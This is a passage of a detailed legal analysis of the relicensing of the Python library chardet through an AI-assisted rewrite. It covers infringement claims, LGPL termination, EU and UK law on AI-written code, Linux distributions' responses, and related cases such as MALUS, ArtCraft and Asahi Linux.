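Blanchard stresses that git blame attributes 510 of the 567 lines in `universaldetector.py`, or 90 percent, to him, though he does not expressly claim a right to relicense the file. It attributes 32 lines to Pilgrim and 25 to other contributors. Under copyright law, writing 90 percent of a file does not entitle anyone to relicense the other 10 percent. Some of Blanchard's 510 lines may also contain Mozilla's expression in revised form. He could use the MIT license for a function he wrote from scratch, but not for the whole file.

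The null-byte check and the map of encoding names are the two passages that most resemble the new code, and Blanchard's totals don't show who wrote them. If he wrote them without adapting anyone else's work, he may reuse them under any license. If they came from another contributor, he has to rely on his argument that copyright does not protect them.

A court would more likely treat each later release of chardet as a derivative work of the earlier ones than as part of a joint work. Joint authors must intend to combine their contributions into one work when they write them, and Pilgrim finished his translation years before Blanchard joined. If chardet were a joint work, Blanchard would not have needed a rewrite to change the license, because each joint author may grant nonexclusive licenses to the whole work without the others' consent, provided they share any profits.

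### Who could sue for infringement

Only the owner of an exclusive right in the copied material can sue for copyright infringement. ShiftMag reports that people in the GitHub discussion offered to fund lawsuits. They could pay Pilgrim's lawyers but could not sue in their own names. Users of chardet could not sue either, and writing the license does not by itself give the Free Software Foundation the right to sue.

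An owner could sue Blanchard or any company that distributes version 7, but would have to prove that the release copied protected expression belonging to that owner. For example, if an expert found that the new code had kept Mozilla's arrangement of probers, Pilgrim might lose because he did not create that arrangement.

The owner of a US work must also register the copyright before suing. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the owner must wait until the Copyright Office has acted on the registration application. The owner generally has three years from the infringement to sue.

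Late registration is allowed, but it limits what the owner can recover. Only an owner who registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication can seek statutory damages and attorney's fees. Statutory damages require no proof of loss and range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 for willful infringement. Pilgrim published his translation in 2006. If he had not registered it before version 7.0.0 came out, he could seek only his actual losses, Blanchard's profits and an injunction. Both versions of chardet are free, so the losses and profits would probably be close to zero. Pilgrim would also have to pay his own lawyers, so Corbet is right to call a lawsuit "an expensive and uncertain prospect at best".

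An injunction would therefore be the main reason to sue. In the leading case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a competitor copied files from an open source model railway software project without giving the credit the project's license required. The Federal Circuit held that the license terms were conditions on the permission to copy, so someone who broke them could be liable for infringement as well as breach of contract. It also recognised that programmers can have an economic interest in software they give away. The trial court still refused a preliminary injunction when the case returned to it, because Jacobsen had not shown enough evidence of harm.

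Pilgrim asked the maintainers to "revert the project to its original license", but even an injunction might not achieve that. A court would more likely forbid Blanchard to distribute the infringing code. He could then either comply with the LGPL or remove the copied passage and keep 0BSD for the rest, much as Altai replaced the copied parts of its program.

A takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is cheaper than a lawsuit and does not require copyright registration. An owner could send one to GitHub, identifying the original work and the infringing material. If Blanchard disputed the notice, GitHub could restore the code unless the owner promptly sued. Pilgrim's objection would not have qualified as a notice because it did not identify any copied material.

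### When the LGPL terminates

Under section 8 of LGPL 2.1, anyone who distributes the library in a way the license does not allow automatically loses their rights under it. If version 7.0.0 was a derivative work, Blanchard may have lost his permission to use other people's chardet code when he released it. He would then have had no right to distribute even version 6.0.0, except for the parts he owned. People who had received the old releases from him would keep their licenses as long as they complied with the terms.

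Version 2.1 gives a violator no period in which to correct the mistake and recover these rights, but version 3 permanently restores them to a first-time violator who corrects the violation within 30 days of the owner's notice. The old chardet was available under version 2.1 "or any later version", so Blanchard could argue that he was entitled to version 3's terms. Those terms would not have helped him if Pilgrim's objection counted as notice, because the project was still under a permissive license more than 30 days later.

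If version 7.0.0 is independent, none of this applies, and Blanchard still has the same rights in the old library as anyone else.

### The contract claim in the Vizio case

The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy is trying to establish, in a lawsuit against Vizio, that consumers can enforce the GPL and LGPL. Copyright owners brought all the earlier US cases over version 2 of the GPL, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software on it and asked for the source code. It found Vizio's responses inadequate and sued in October 2021. The complaint also covers software under LGPL 2.1.

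Software Freedom Conservancy argues that Vizio accepted a contract with the programmers when it used their code, and that buyers are third-party beneficiaries, people outside a contract who can enforce it because its parties intended it to benefit them. Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* says the organization seeks no money, only specific performance, meaning a court order that Vizio supply the source code.

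Vizio replied that federal copyright law overrides such a claim. A federal judge disagreed and returned the case to a California court, because the duty to provide source code adds an "extra element" to what copyright covers. The California judge also ruled against Vizio on this point in December 2023 (DLA Piper, *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue*, 2024).

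Vizio won a narrower ruling two years later in Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). According to Baker Botts, the judge held that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let buyers reinstall modified software, or to ensure that the device still works afterwards. Conservancy calls the ruling irrelevant because it never claimed that modified devices had to keep working.

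In February 2026 the judge sent the rest of the case to trial, finding it unsettled whether buyers can enforce the license, partly because the two sides dispute what the license was intended to do. Software Freedom Conservancy also makes a more ordinary contract claim, that a menu on the television offered the source code and one of Conservancy's employees accepted the offer through customer support. The two sides disagree about who made the request and when. The trial was due in August, but in early December Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026".

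A victory for Conservancy would do little for chardet's users directly, because Blanchard already publishes the source code of version 7 and users may do everything with it that the LGPL allowed. They do lose a claim against other distributors, since a company may now sell a product containing a modified chardet 7 and keep its changes secret. If version 7 were legally still under the LGPL, a buyer of that product might use Conservancy's theory to demand the changes, but would first have to prove that version 7 is a derivative work.

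### Whether any claim survives without copying

A contract can forbid things that copyright law allows. In 2017, the Fourth Circuit upheld a judgment for SAS Institute against World Programming for breach of contract. World Programming had bought a copy of the SAS software under a license that prohibited reverse engineering, then used it to develop a competing product.

The LGPL has no comparable term, and its copyleft condition covers only what copyright covers. Even if a court treats the license as a contract that Blanchard accepted with the earlier releases, he did not promise to put every later encoding detector under the LGPL, as Pilgrim's argument from exposure would require. If the rewrite copied no protected expression, Pilgrim's claim under the license therefore fails in both copyright and contract.

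### The name chardet

Trademark law protects names that the public uses to identify who is responsible for a product. In the United States, a person gains trademark rights by using a name, even if the product is free. In *Planetary Motion v. Techsplosion* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit held that a programmer had acquired rights in the name "Coolmail" by distributing an email program under the GPL.

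The record supports Meeker's suggestion that Blanchard may effectively control the name chardet. He has made nearly 700 commits, while the next most active contributor has made 48, according to ShiftMag. Pilgrim left in 2011, and US law presumes that an owner has abandoned a trademark after three years without using it. The name may also have no owner. It looks like a shortened description of what the library does, and a descriptive name gets protection only once people associate it with a particular source. A successful trademark claim could force Blanchard to rename the project but not to change its license.

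Luka Kladaric's criticism in ShiftMag is mainly about trust. Kladaric argues that "the value isn't in the code, the value is in the name", because thousands of projects already list chardet as a dependency, and that Blanchard used that trust to distribute a program Blanchard himself calls independent. Kladaric thinks Blanchard should have published the new detector as "chardetect" under MIT and kept chardet 6 under the LGPL, with security fixes only. Kladaric also claims that Pilgrim would then have had no grounds to object, but this goes too far because a new name would not make copied code lawful.

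Blanchard agrees that a different name would have prevented most of the controversy. He says that keeping the old name spares users a slow migration and, because so many people download chardet, could measurably reduce energy use. A new package would also have meant showing warnings to everyone who installed the old one.

These are good reasons to keep the name, but they do not explain why the update had to change the license. As Kladaric notes, the package's name on PyPI does not affect whether it can be admitted to Python's standard library. Blanchard could have released version 7 as chardet under the LGPL and offered the same code under MIT as a separate package. Users would have had the faster detector without an unexpected license change. Pilgrim could still have challenged the MIT package, but he would have had little reason to object to the update itself.

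## How the answer differs outside the United States

People download chardet worldwide, and each country applies its own copyright law to copying within its borders. Blanchard has a stronger argument in the European Union than in the United States that he could keep the old interface and detection methods. But his position is weaker there if version 7.0.0 still contains protected material from earlier versions, because EU law has no general fair-use defense. Countries' laws also differ on whether he owns a copyright in the code Claude wrote.

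### The EU Software Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), usually called the Software Directive, replaced a very similar directive from 1991. Member states must put its rules into their national law. It protects a program that is original, meaning that it is "the author's own intellectual creation". Protection covers the program's expression "in any form" but not the ideas and principles behind any part of it, including its interfaces. Algorithms are also unprotected to the extent that they consist of ideas and principles.

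The Directive also protects preparatory design material that can later result in a program. In 1991 that meant a plan detailed enough for programmers to work from. A coding agent needs much less detail, so a developer might argue that the rule now covers requirements and prompts. Blanchard would gain little from this argument, because his requirements mostly state ideas.

Article 4 gives the copyright owner control over copying, even temporary copying, and over the "translation, adaptation, arrangement and any other alteration" of a program. The right over alterations is much like the US right over derivative works, so Corbet's imagined Lisp version of the old chardet would need permission in Europe too.

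Article 5(3) allows anyone entitled to use a copy of a program to observe, study and test it while running it, to work out the ideas behind it. A license cannot take this right away. The right covers the tests Claude ran on old versions of chardet.

Article 6 covers decompilation, which means reconstructing something like source code from a program's machine-readable form. It allows this without permission only when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs. The information needed for compatibility must not already be readily available, and the decompilation must cover only the parts of the program needed for it. Nobody may use the results to write a program "substantially similar in its expression".

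The exception hardly matters for chardet, because its source code is public and the LGPL lets anyone copy and study it. It would matter more for ArtCraft, which *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes as an open source suite that a developer reportedly built with Claude to recreate seven Adobe applications. Adobe keeps the source code of its applications secret. ArtCraft's makers say they relied on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves. If they did, they face much less legal risk under the Directive than someone who gives a model decompiled Photoshop code and asks for a replacement.

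### SAS Institute v. World Programming

SAS Institute and World Programming, whose US lawsuits were discussed earlier, also litigated in Europe. World Programming had written software to run customers' scripts written in SAS's programming language, and tried to make it produce the same outputs as SAS's software from the same inputs. The English High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). There was no finding that World Programming had seen SAS's source code or copied its structure.

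The CJEU held in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) that a program's functionality, its programming language and the format of its data files are not forms of expression of the program. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let its owner monopolize ideas. It also cited the European Commission's 1980s explanation that other authors may write similar or even identical programs as long as they don't copy. The English High Court applied the ruling in January 2013 and, according to Fieldfisher's *English High Court applies European software ruling in SAS v WPL*, confirmed that copyright in a program does not stop others from copying its functionality.

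The European and American rulings differed more on contract law. World Programming had studied SAS's software under a license that restricted its use. The CJEU held that a copyright owner cannot use a license to stop a lawful user from working out a program's underlying ideas, as long as the user only runs the program in ways the license permits. In the United States, the Fourth Circuit upheld a judgment for SAS for breach of contract, based partly on the license's ban on reverse engineering.

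Under the ruling, Blanchard could reproduce the old chardet's behavior, down to identical results for every file. The ruling also supports his use of the old public interface. The judges said that keywords, options and default values are not intellectual creations in isolation, though an author may show creativity in choosing and combining them. They were discussing SAS's user manual, but the same reasoning should apply to `detect()`, its parameters and the default threshold of 0.20, and there is little room for creativity in combining so few items. Blanchard could therefore reach roughly the result of *Google v. Oracle* without relying on fair use.

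In a passage less favorable to him, the judges warned that someone who obtained the part of the source code that deals with a language or file format, and used it to create similar elements in another program, could be committing partial reproduction. The warning didn't apply to World Programming because it had only observed and tested the software. Claude's subagents read all of `universaldetector.py` to make version 7 accept the old parameters, which is close to what the judges warned about.

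Even so, reading the file would not by itself make the new code infringe. Copyright protects a part of a program only if that part expresses its author's intellectual creation, and a threshold or a parameter name probably doesn't. Blanchard also appears to have written most of that file himself. But the passage means he cannot rely on the simplest part of the ruling, under which a lawful user who never had the source code and only studied the program's behavior cannot have infringed its copyright.

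### Sony v. Datel

The CJEU considered the limits of program expression again in a case about video game cheats. Datel sold software for Sony's PlayStation Portable that ran alongside a racing game and changed values the game had stored in memory, which let players use the speed booster without limit. The software did not change the game's code, but Sony argued that it still altered the game without permission. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether the Directive protected the values stored in memory.

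In *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024), the CJEU held that the Software Directive does not protect the values of variables that a running program stores in memory, as long as those values do not allow anyone to reproduce the program. The court said the Directive protects only the author's creation as it appears in the text of the source and object code, and therefore only the program's "literal expression".

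Read strictly, this is much narrower than the *Altai* test, which can protect a program's architecture. Anyone could copy the old chardet's system of probers and group probers, and only the code implementing it would be protected. Blanchard's similarity scores would then largely settle the question, since they measure how much of that code remains in version 7.0.

That reading probably goes too far. The copyright owner still has the exclusive right to translate a program, and a translation into another programming language may keep almost none of the original text. The judges also repeated an earlier definition of expression as whatever permits a program's reproduction "in different computer languages". They did not have to decide a dispute over copied architecture, because the German court had already noted that Datel did not reproduce the internal structure and organization of Sony's software.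 If a model paraphrased each function of a program in the same order, a national court could still hold that it had copied the program's expression.

The ruling applies more clearly to chardet's detection methods. According to the CJEU, competitors may build on an identical idea if they write their own implementation. Blanchard replaced the old method of ranking characters and sorting pairs into four classes, but he could have kept it as long as the new code did not copy the old code.

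The EU also has a database right, which could matter for the tables carried over from version 6.0.0. It protects a substantial investment in collecting or checking data, even when the data are plain facts. US law has no such protection under *Feist*. But Blanchard says he compiled the map of languages himself, so it is hard to see who could use the database right against him.

### Chan-jo Jun's question about architecture

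Two weeks after the chardet release, Jun and Kotulla (2026) gave a talk titled *AI-Generated Code* at the FOSS Backstage conference in Berlin. Jun, the German attorney whom Blanchard cites, specializes in software licensing, and Andreas Kotulla runs a software analysis company. They write in their abstract that AI coding tools copy more often than many people believe, and that anyone who puts AI-generated code into circulation has "conditional intent" to infringe. In German law, this roughly means foreseeing that a violation may happen and accepting the risk.

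That argument would be easy to make against Blanchard, because he acknowledges that his instructions to Claude could not eliminate the risk of copying. Intent would matter in deciding damages or a criminal charge, but it would not make independent code a copy. A German court can also issue an injunction against someone who infringed innocently.

The abstract does not mention chardet. Blanchard is the source for Jun's question about whether the old "functionality architecture" survives, and he has an interest in how people understand it. He is also the source for the concession that a genuinely new architecture could make relicensing legal, whatever tool the developer used. That concession would be significant from a lawyer who warns so strongly about AI-generated code.

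The phrase "functionality architecture" in Jun's test is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's rulings, because functionality is not protected. Architecture could matter, but only where it reflects a programmer's creative choices and not just the principle behind the program. If courts apply the words "literal expression" as written, Jun's test is stricter than the law. Version 7.0.0 would still pass Jun's test if Blanchard's comparison of the two designs is accurate.

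### Who owns AI-written code in the EU, the UK and China

Most EU countries would probably agree with the United States that nobody owns code written entirely by Claude. FSFE (2025), a European group that promotes free software, explains that originality in EU law depends on the author's "free and creative choices". Its *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) describes a 2024 survey in which most member states thought existing copyright principles already dealt with AI output. They accepted that work made wholly by a model has no copyright, but that partly generated work can have it if a person made a significant creative contribution.

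According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the prevailing opinion is that purely machine-generated code likely lacks the personal creation that copyright requires, though the CJEU has not yet confirmed this. Blanchard's claim to version 7 is therefore about as weak in Germany or France as in the United States.

FSFE treats the UK and Ireland as outliers. Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works, which the Act defines as works with no human author. Whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as the author, and protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year it was made.

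Blanchard is the obvious candidate for author of chardet 7, since he set up the sessions, wrote the requirements and directed Claude. Someone could argue that Anthropic made the necessary arrangements by building the model. In *Nova v. Mazooma* (2006), an English judge held that the designer of an arcade pool game, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. But Blanchard contributed far more than a player does. Even if Anthropic were the author, Blanchard might own the copyright, because under UK law Anthropic could have a copyright to transfer to him through the assignment in its terms.

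However, a work must also be original. UK courts still use the EU test, under which a work must be the author's own intellectual creation, and a work with no human author seems unlikely to pass. Some lawyers therefore think section 9(3) protects little or nothing. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government said it would favor removing the protection unless it received evidence that the provision was useful. If Parliament repeals section 9(3), UK law will be much closer to the law in the rest of Europe.

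Chinese courts have been more willing than US authorities to treat writing prompts as authorship. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an image that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judges found that Li had made creative choices by selecting and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and adjusting the result. The US Copyright Office generally rejects that reasoning for prompts.

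Later Chinese decisions show that courts do not protect AI output automatically. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI-generated images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because she could not show enough original input. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected the claim of a man who had no original records of how he made an image and offered only a later re-creation. Blanchard has better evidence because he kept his transcripts. However, these cases were about pictures, and a request for a faster detector leaves less room for personal expression than a request for a portrait.

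Before Blanchard switched to 0BSD, a user who deleted the MIT notice from a file that Claude wrote might have infringed Blanchard's copyright in the UK or China, but not in the United States.

### One download under two laws

Suppose an expert finds 30 lines in chardet 7's compatibility code that closely follow protected code written by Pilgrim. A company in Ohio and another in Bavaria install the same release from PyPI and include it in closed-source products, which each company sells in its own country.

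The Ohio company could argue fair use if Pilgrim sued it. A court might accept this for so few functional lines, although the argument would be weaker than Google's. The Bavarian company could not argue fair use and would need one of the specific exceptions in EU law. Article 6 would not help because the company decompiled nothing and the source was already public. Its only permission to use the 30 lines would come from the LGPL, whose terms it had not followed, so a German court could order it to stop selling the product. Neither court would have to follow the other, so the same file could be lawful in Ohio and infringing in Bavaria.

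Pilgrim could also sue more easily in Germany because he would not have to register his copyright first. German courts have enforced the GPL since 2004, when a Munich court issued an injunction against the networking company Sitecom. But he would still have to identify the copied lines. In 2016 a Hamburg court dismissed Linux developer Christoph Hellwig's case against VMware because he had not shown clearly enough which of his protected code was in VMware's product.

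## How distributors and other projects responded

After Blanchard published chardet 7.0.0, three major Linux distributions, Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu, appear to have stayed with older releases under the LGPL. Only Fedora's choice has a documented connection to the license dispute.

### What the distributions ship

Three days after the release, Beasley, who maintains Fedora's chardet package, told the distribution's legal mailing list that there was no great rush to decide because the package could stay at 6.0.0 for quite a while. But Beasley expected more projects to do what Blanchard had done, so Fedora might need a general policy even if it could avoid deciding about chardet.

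Richard Fontana replied that Fedora does not usually question a project's decision to change its own license, though it has made exceptions. He wanted Red Hat to be consistent because the company faced the same issue in at least one setting outside Fedora. Two weeks later he wrote that he was not persuaded that 7.0.0 was a derivative work, but Fedora still did not move to version 7.

The package lists in Fedora's *python3-chardet*, NeuroDebian's *python3-chardet* and Ubuntu's *python3-chardet* give these versions:

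| Distribution | chardet version | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fedora 44, 45 and Rawhide (the development version) | 6.0.0.post1 | September 2026 |
| Fedora 43 and EPEL 10 (extra packages for Red Hat's business system) | 5.2.0 | September 2026 |
| Debian 13, testing and unstable | 5.2.0 | August 2026 |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | 5.2.0 | January 2026 |

Debian's version of chardet is weak evidence of its view of the rewrite, because the last upload was in January 2025, more than a year before the dispute, according to Debian's *News for package chardet*. Debian had not packaged 6.0.0 either. Ubuntu copies the package from Debian unchanged, and a user who asked for the new version in *Request to update Chardet to v7 for 26.04* was told that Debian would have to take it first. Ubuntu 26.04 therefore very probably still has 5.2.0, although its package list dates from before the rewrite.

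Users of distributions that wait miss the gains in accuracy and speed that Blanchard reports. In his benchmarks in PyPI's *chardet*, version 7.7.0 gets 99.7 percent of 3,138 test files right, compared with 84.4 percent for 6.0.0, and processes 3,125 files a second instead of 9. People who install chardet from PyPI get version 7 by default, so the distributions' caution protects only those who use their packages.

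Another participant in the Fedora discussion said that OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has taken the position that it should not accept AI-generated code for redistribution while there is doubt about which license will eventually apply. That reason became much weaker for chardet when Blanchard switched to 0BSD. The possibility that version 7 contains someone else's code is a better reason for caution.

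OpenBSD may also find the policy hard to apply to code from other projects. OSNews' *OpenBSD and slopcode* reports a complaint that AI-generated code in tmux, a program for managing terminal sessions, had entered OpenBSD's base system. The lead developers had not answered nearly six weeks after someone asked whether this was acceptable.

### Projects that depend on chardet

Some users had already left chardet because of the LGPL. Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs, relied on the requests library, which required chardet. Apache does not release software with a mandatory LGPL dependency. An Apache issue describes how Apache developers worked with the maintainers of requests and charset-normalizer until requests could use charset-normalizer instead.

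After the rewrite, an Airflow developer told colleagues that they could use chardet again if the new license held up, but he saw nothing for the project to do yet. The requests project seemed more eager to use it. A developer who posts as Foxboron linked to a comment on the project's issue tracker and described it as a plan to switch to chardet 7 because of the MIT license.

Audrey Feldroy had the opposite problem with two projects she maintains: Cookiecutter, which creates new software projects from templates, and binaryornot, which Cookiecutter uses to tell binary files from text. A new Cookiecutter release began printing a warning about chardet because binaryornot required a version below 7. Updating that requirement would normally be a small job.

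In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy calls version 7 a promising rewrite and says there were valid arguments on both sides of the dispute. But Feldroy did not want to get involved or have users worry about licenses. After trying an alternative, Feldroy removed chardet from binaryornot "for now" and replaced it with a decision tree, which classifies files through a series of yes-or-no tests.

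The replacement took more work than expected. The classifier in binaryornot 0.5.0 made mistakes, so Feldroy added checks of file extensions and of the opening bytes that identify many file types. That turned a planned small fix into version 0.6.0. Feldroy still wanted to improve the classifier before moving Cookiecutter to the new binaryornot.

binaryornot had used chardet under the LGPL, and Feldroy does not mention any problem with that license. The uncertainty about the new one was enough to make a volunteer drop the library. Blanchard changed the license to make chardet easier to adopt, and for this project the change had the opposite effect.

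### Software Freedom Conservancy's study

Bradley Kuhn, who posts as bkuhn, announced that he was leading an analysis of the chardet case at Software Freedom Conservancy. He promised to publish the results and warned that the work would take a long time, "for good reason". As of early December 2026, Conservancy does not appear to have published them.

Kuhn also advised anyone who uses chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime. The advice matters most to companies that modify chardet 7 and ship it in a closed product, since they would be breaking the LGPL if it still applies. A company that only runs the library on its own servers faces much less risk, because the LGPL also permits that. A lawyer can compare the risk of using version 7 with the burden of staying on 6.0.0 and complying with its license, but can't say for certain how a court would rule.

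### MALUS

MALUS is a website that offers AI-made "clean room" copies of open source programs without the original licenses. Dylan Ayrey, the founder of Truffle Security, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations, presented the idea at FOSDEM, an open source conference in Brussels. According to Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026), they announced the launch at the end of their talk.

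Reports differ on whether MALUS is a real service. Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, calls it "brutal satire" but says it took a moment to confirm that the site was a joke. *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source Into the Public Domain* describes a mock website for a fake service. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* agrees that MALUS is satire, but reports that it works as advertised and belongs to a real company that earns money from it. This last account is the most specific. The most likely explanation is that Ayrey and Nolan made their point by building a satirical site that also sells a working service.

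They had a serious argument. According to their FOSDEM abstract, AI agents can already recreate 90 percent of the open source supply chain in seconds. The abstract also says that in 2025 the database company MongoDB used an agent to recreate thousands of lines from a copyleft project, then released the result under the Apache license and left the prompts in the repository.

Theodore Tso, a longtime Linux kernel developer, pointed out in *Re: LLM based rewrites* (2026) that the speakers had demonstrated the method on very simple pieces of JavaScript, and he doubted that it would work on anything like the kernel. He described a procedure in which one model writes a specification and a second model turns it into code. The specification may include any security flaw in the original design, and the second model can add new ones.

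That procedure separates the two roles better than Blanchard did. If the second MALUS model receives only the specification, its context contains less of the original than Claude's did. This helps the customer but is not a complete defense, because the second model may have been trained on the original program.

In other respects, a MALUS customer is worse off than Blanchard. Blanchard understood encoding detection, reviewed the output and published a comparison of the two designs. Someone who orders a copy of an unfamiliar library may be unable to tell whether it contains a protected function. The purpose is also harder to defend, because MALUS advertises freedom from attribution and copyleft, while Blanchard wanted a faster and more accurate detector as well as a new license. If the code did infringe, a copyright owner could use the advertising to argue that the infringement was willful.

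### ArtCraft

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas drew attention with ArtCraft, an open source suite that recreates seven Adobe applications. Guadamuz reports that Thomas wrote it in Rust using Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so if Thomas used it for the whole project, the work took about two weeks.

ArtCraft's website and GitHub page call the applications clean-room reimplementations that copy none of Adobe's code or assets. PhotoCraft, the image editor, relies on Adobe's published specification for Photoshop's PSD files. But Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project yet knows how much of the code Claude wrote, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room claim is true.

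The main difference from chardet is that Adobe's source code is secret. Thomas could not simply have told Claude to open an old file, and Claude presumably did not train on the code of the current applications. If the account on ArtCraft's pages is accurate, Adobe would find it much harder to prove that Thomas copied its code than Pilgrim would in a case against Blanchard. The new names also help Thomas, because nobody receives PhotoCraft as an update to Photoshop.

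Other differences favor Adobe. The LGPL gave Blanchard permission to study and copy chardet, but Adobe's customers have only the permission in Adobe's license. If Thomas accepted a ban on reverse engineering, Adobe might sue for breach of contract, as SAS Institute did successfully in the United States. Adobe also sells its programs, so it could claim lost sales, which chardet's owners could not. A graphics program also has icons and screen designs that may be protected, while chardet has almost no user interface.

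ArtCraft might contain code copied from other programs as well as Adobe's, because Claude presumably trained on open source image editors, including the GPL-licensed GIMP. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it answered that it can't always detect when its code resembles code from its training. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one fits the research on memorization. Comparing ArtCraft with Adobe's source alone would therefore not show that it is free of other people's code.

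### Asahi Linux

In November 2026, Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's own processors, announced a license change in the opposite direction, from MIT to version 2 or later of the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project as saying that outsiders tried several times to "hijack" its work to replace the project and make money from it. Asahi says they sometimes took unfinished code from developers' personal copies and published it without credit, or had a language model rewrite it to hide its origin.

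This account comes only from Asahi, and Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) identifies the outsiders only as "various third parties". If the account is accurate, the third parties' position is weaker than Blanchard's. They started with the source and wanted to disguise it, whereas Blanchard tried to keep most of the old code away from Claude, named the project he was replacing and published his transcripts. An attempt to hide where code came from is evidence of copying. They also had no history with the project, so they could not claim any of the material as their own, as Blanchard can with some files.

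The MIT license allows commercial use but not copying without credit, so Asahi's developers already had a claim against people who copied their code and removed their names. Asahi's statement that the license "explicitly allows this" is true only of commercial use.

The GPL gives Asahi more control over people who copy its code openly. Under the MIT license, a company could sell a closed version if it kept Asahi's notice, but under the GPL it will have to publish its source. The GPL adds much less protection against AI rewrites, because neither license applies to a rewrite that keeps no protected expression. Asahi also cannot withdraw the MIT license from code it has already released, so anyone can start from the last MIT version.

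Asahi can add GPL terms without tracking down every contributor, because the MIT license lets recipients pass the code on under stricter terms if they keep its notice. Foxboron cites Forgejo, a code-hosting platform, as a project that did this. A project can't move from a copyleft license to a permissive one without its contributors' agreement, which is why Blanchard needed a rewrite.

Asahi also bans AI-generated contributions. This strengthens its position, because its code should not have the copyright gaps that AI-written modules would create.

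The move also has drawbacks. Asahi originally chose MIT so that other systems, including the BSDs, could share its work, and OpenBSD's support for Apple processors relies on Asahi's startup program, m1n1. Some BSD developers and users have criticized the change. According to Linuxiac, Asahi had begun relicensing its repositories by mid-November but had not finished.

### Whether cheap rewriting ends copyleft

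Corbet expected many more people to strip licenses this way if Blanchard's change stood, and thought the courts might eventually issue a series of conflicting rulings. Meeker also thinks copyleft is dying, but sees a slow decline that began well before AI rewrites. Meeker believes a rewrite is rarely worth the effort because its owner has to maintain it and persuade people to trust it.

The distributions' behavior gives some support to the point about trust. chardet 7 had strong advantages for a rewrite, with the same maintainer, a familiar name and much better test results. Fedora still kept the old version, and Feldroy dropped the library. A stranger with an AI copy of the same code would probably have attracted even fewer users. As ShiftMag notes, PyPI also has no way to split a package name, so the stranger could not send the copy to chardet's existing users as an update.

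But the need for trust limits only rewrites that other people have to adopt. A company that rewrites a library for its own closed product doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company. Tso points out that the public would never know, and that companies could have been paying low-wage programmers to do this for years. On that view, AI mainly lowers the price, perhaps to a few thousand dollars, so far more people can try it. These private rewrites are the more serious threat to copyleft, because a copyright owner who never sees the code cannot compare it with the original.

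The maintenance argument is also weaker now. An agent that can rewrite a library can also fix its bugs, and Blanchard took chardet from 7.0.0 to 7.7.0 in less than eight months, working in his spare time. But he is an expert on the subject, and a company without one would have more trouble judging whether a fix was correct. Tso's doubt that the method works beyond simple programs seems weaker after ArtCraft, if Thomas built it as described. Even so, seven lightweight applications are far from a complete replacement for Adobe's products or the Linux kernel.

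Copyleft probably now protects fast-changing projects better than stable ones. chardet is small and does one well-understood job, so a single good rewrite can replace it. Asahi keeps adding support for new Apple hardware, and graphics acceleration on the M3 chip is still unfinished. A competitor who rewrote Asahi's code today would also have to rewrite later improvements or develop them independently, while someone using the code under the GPL would get them without redoing the work.
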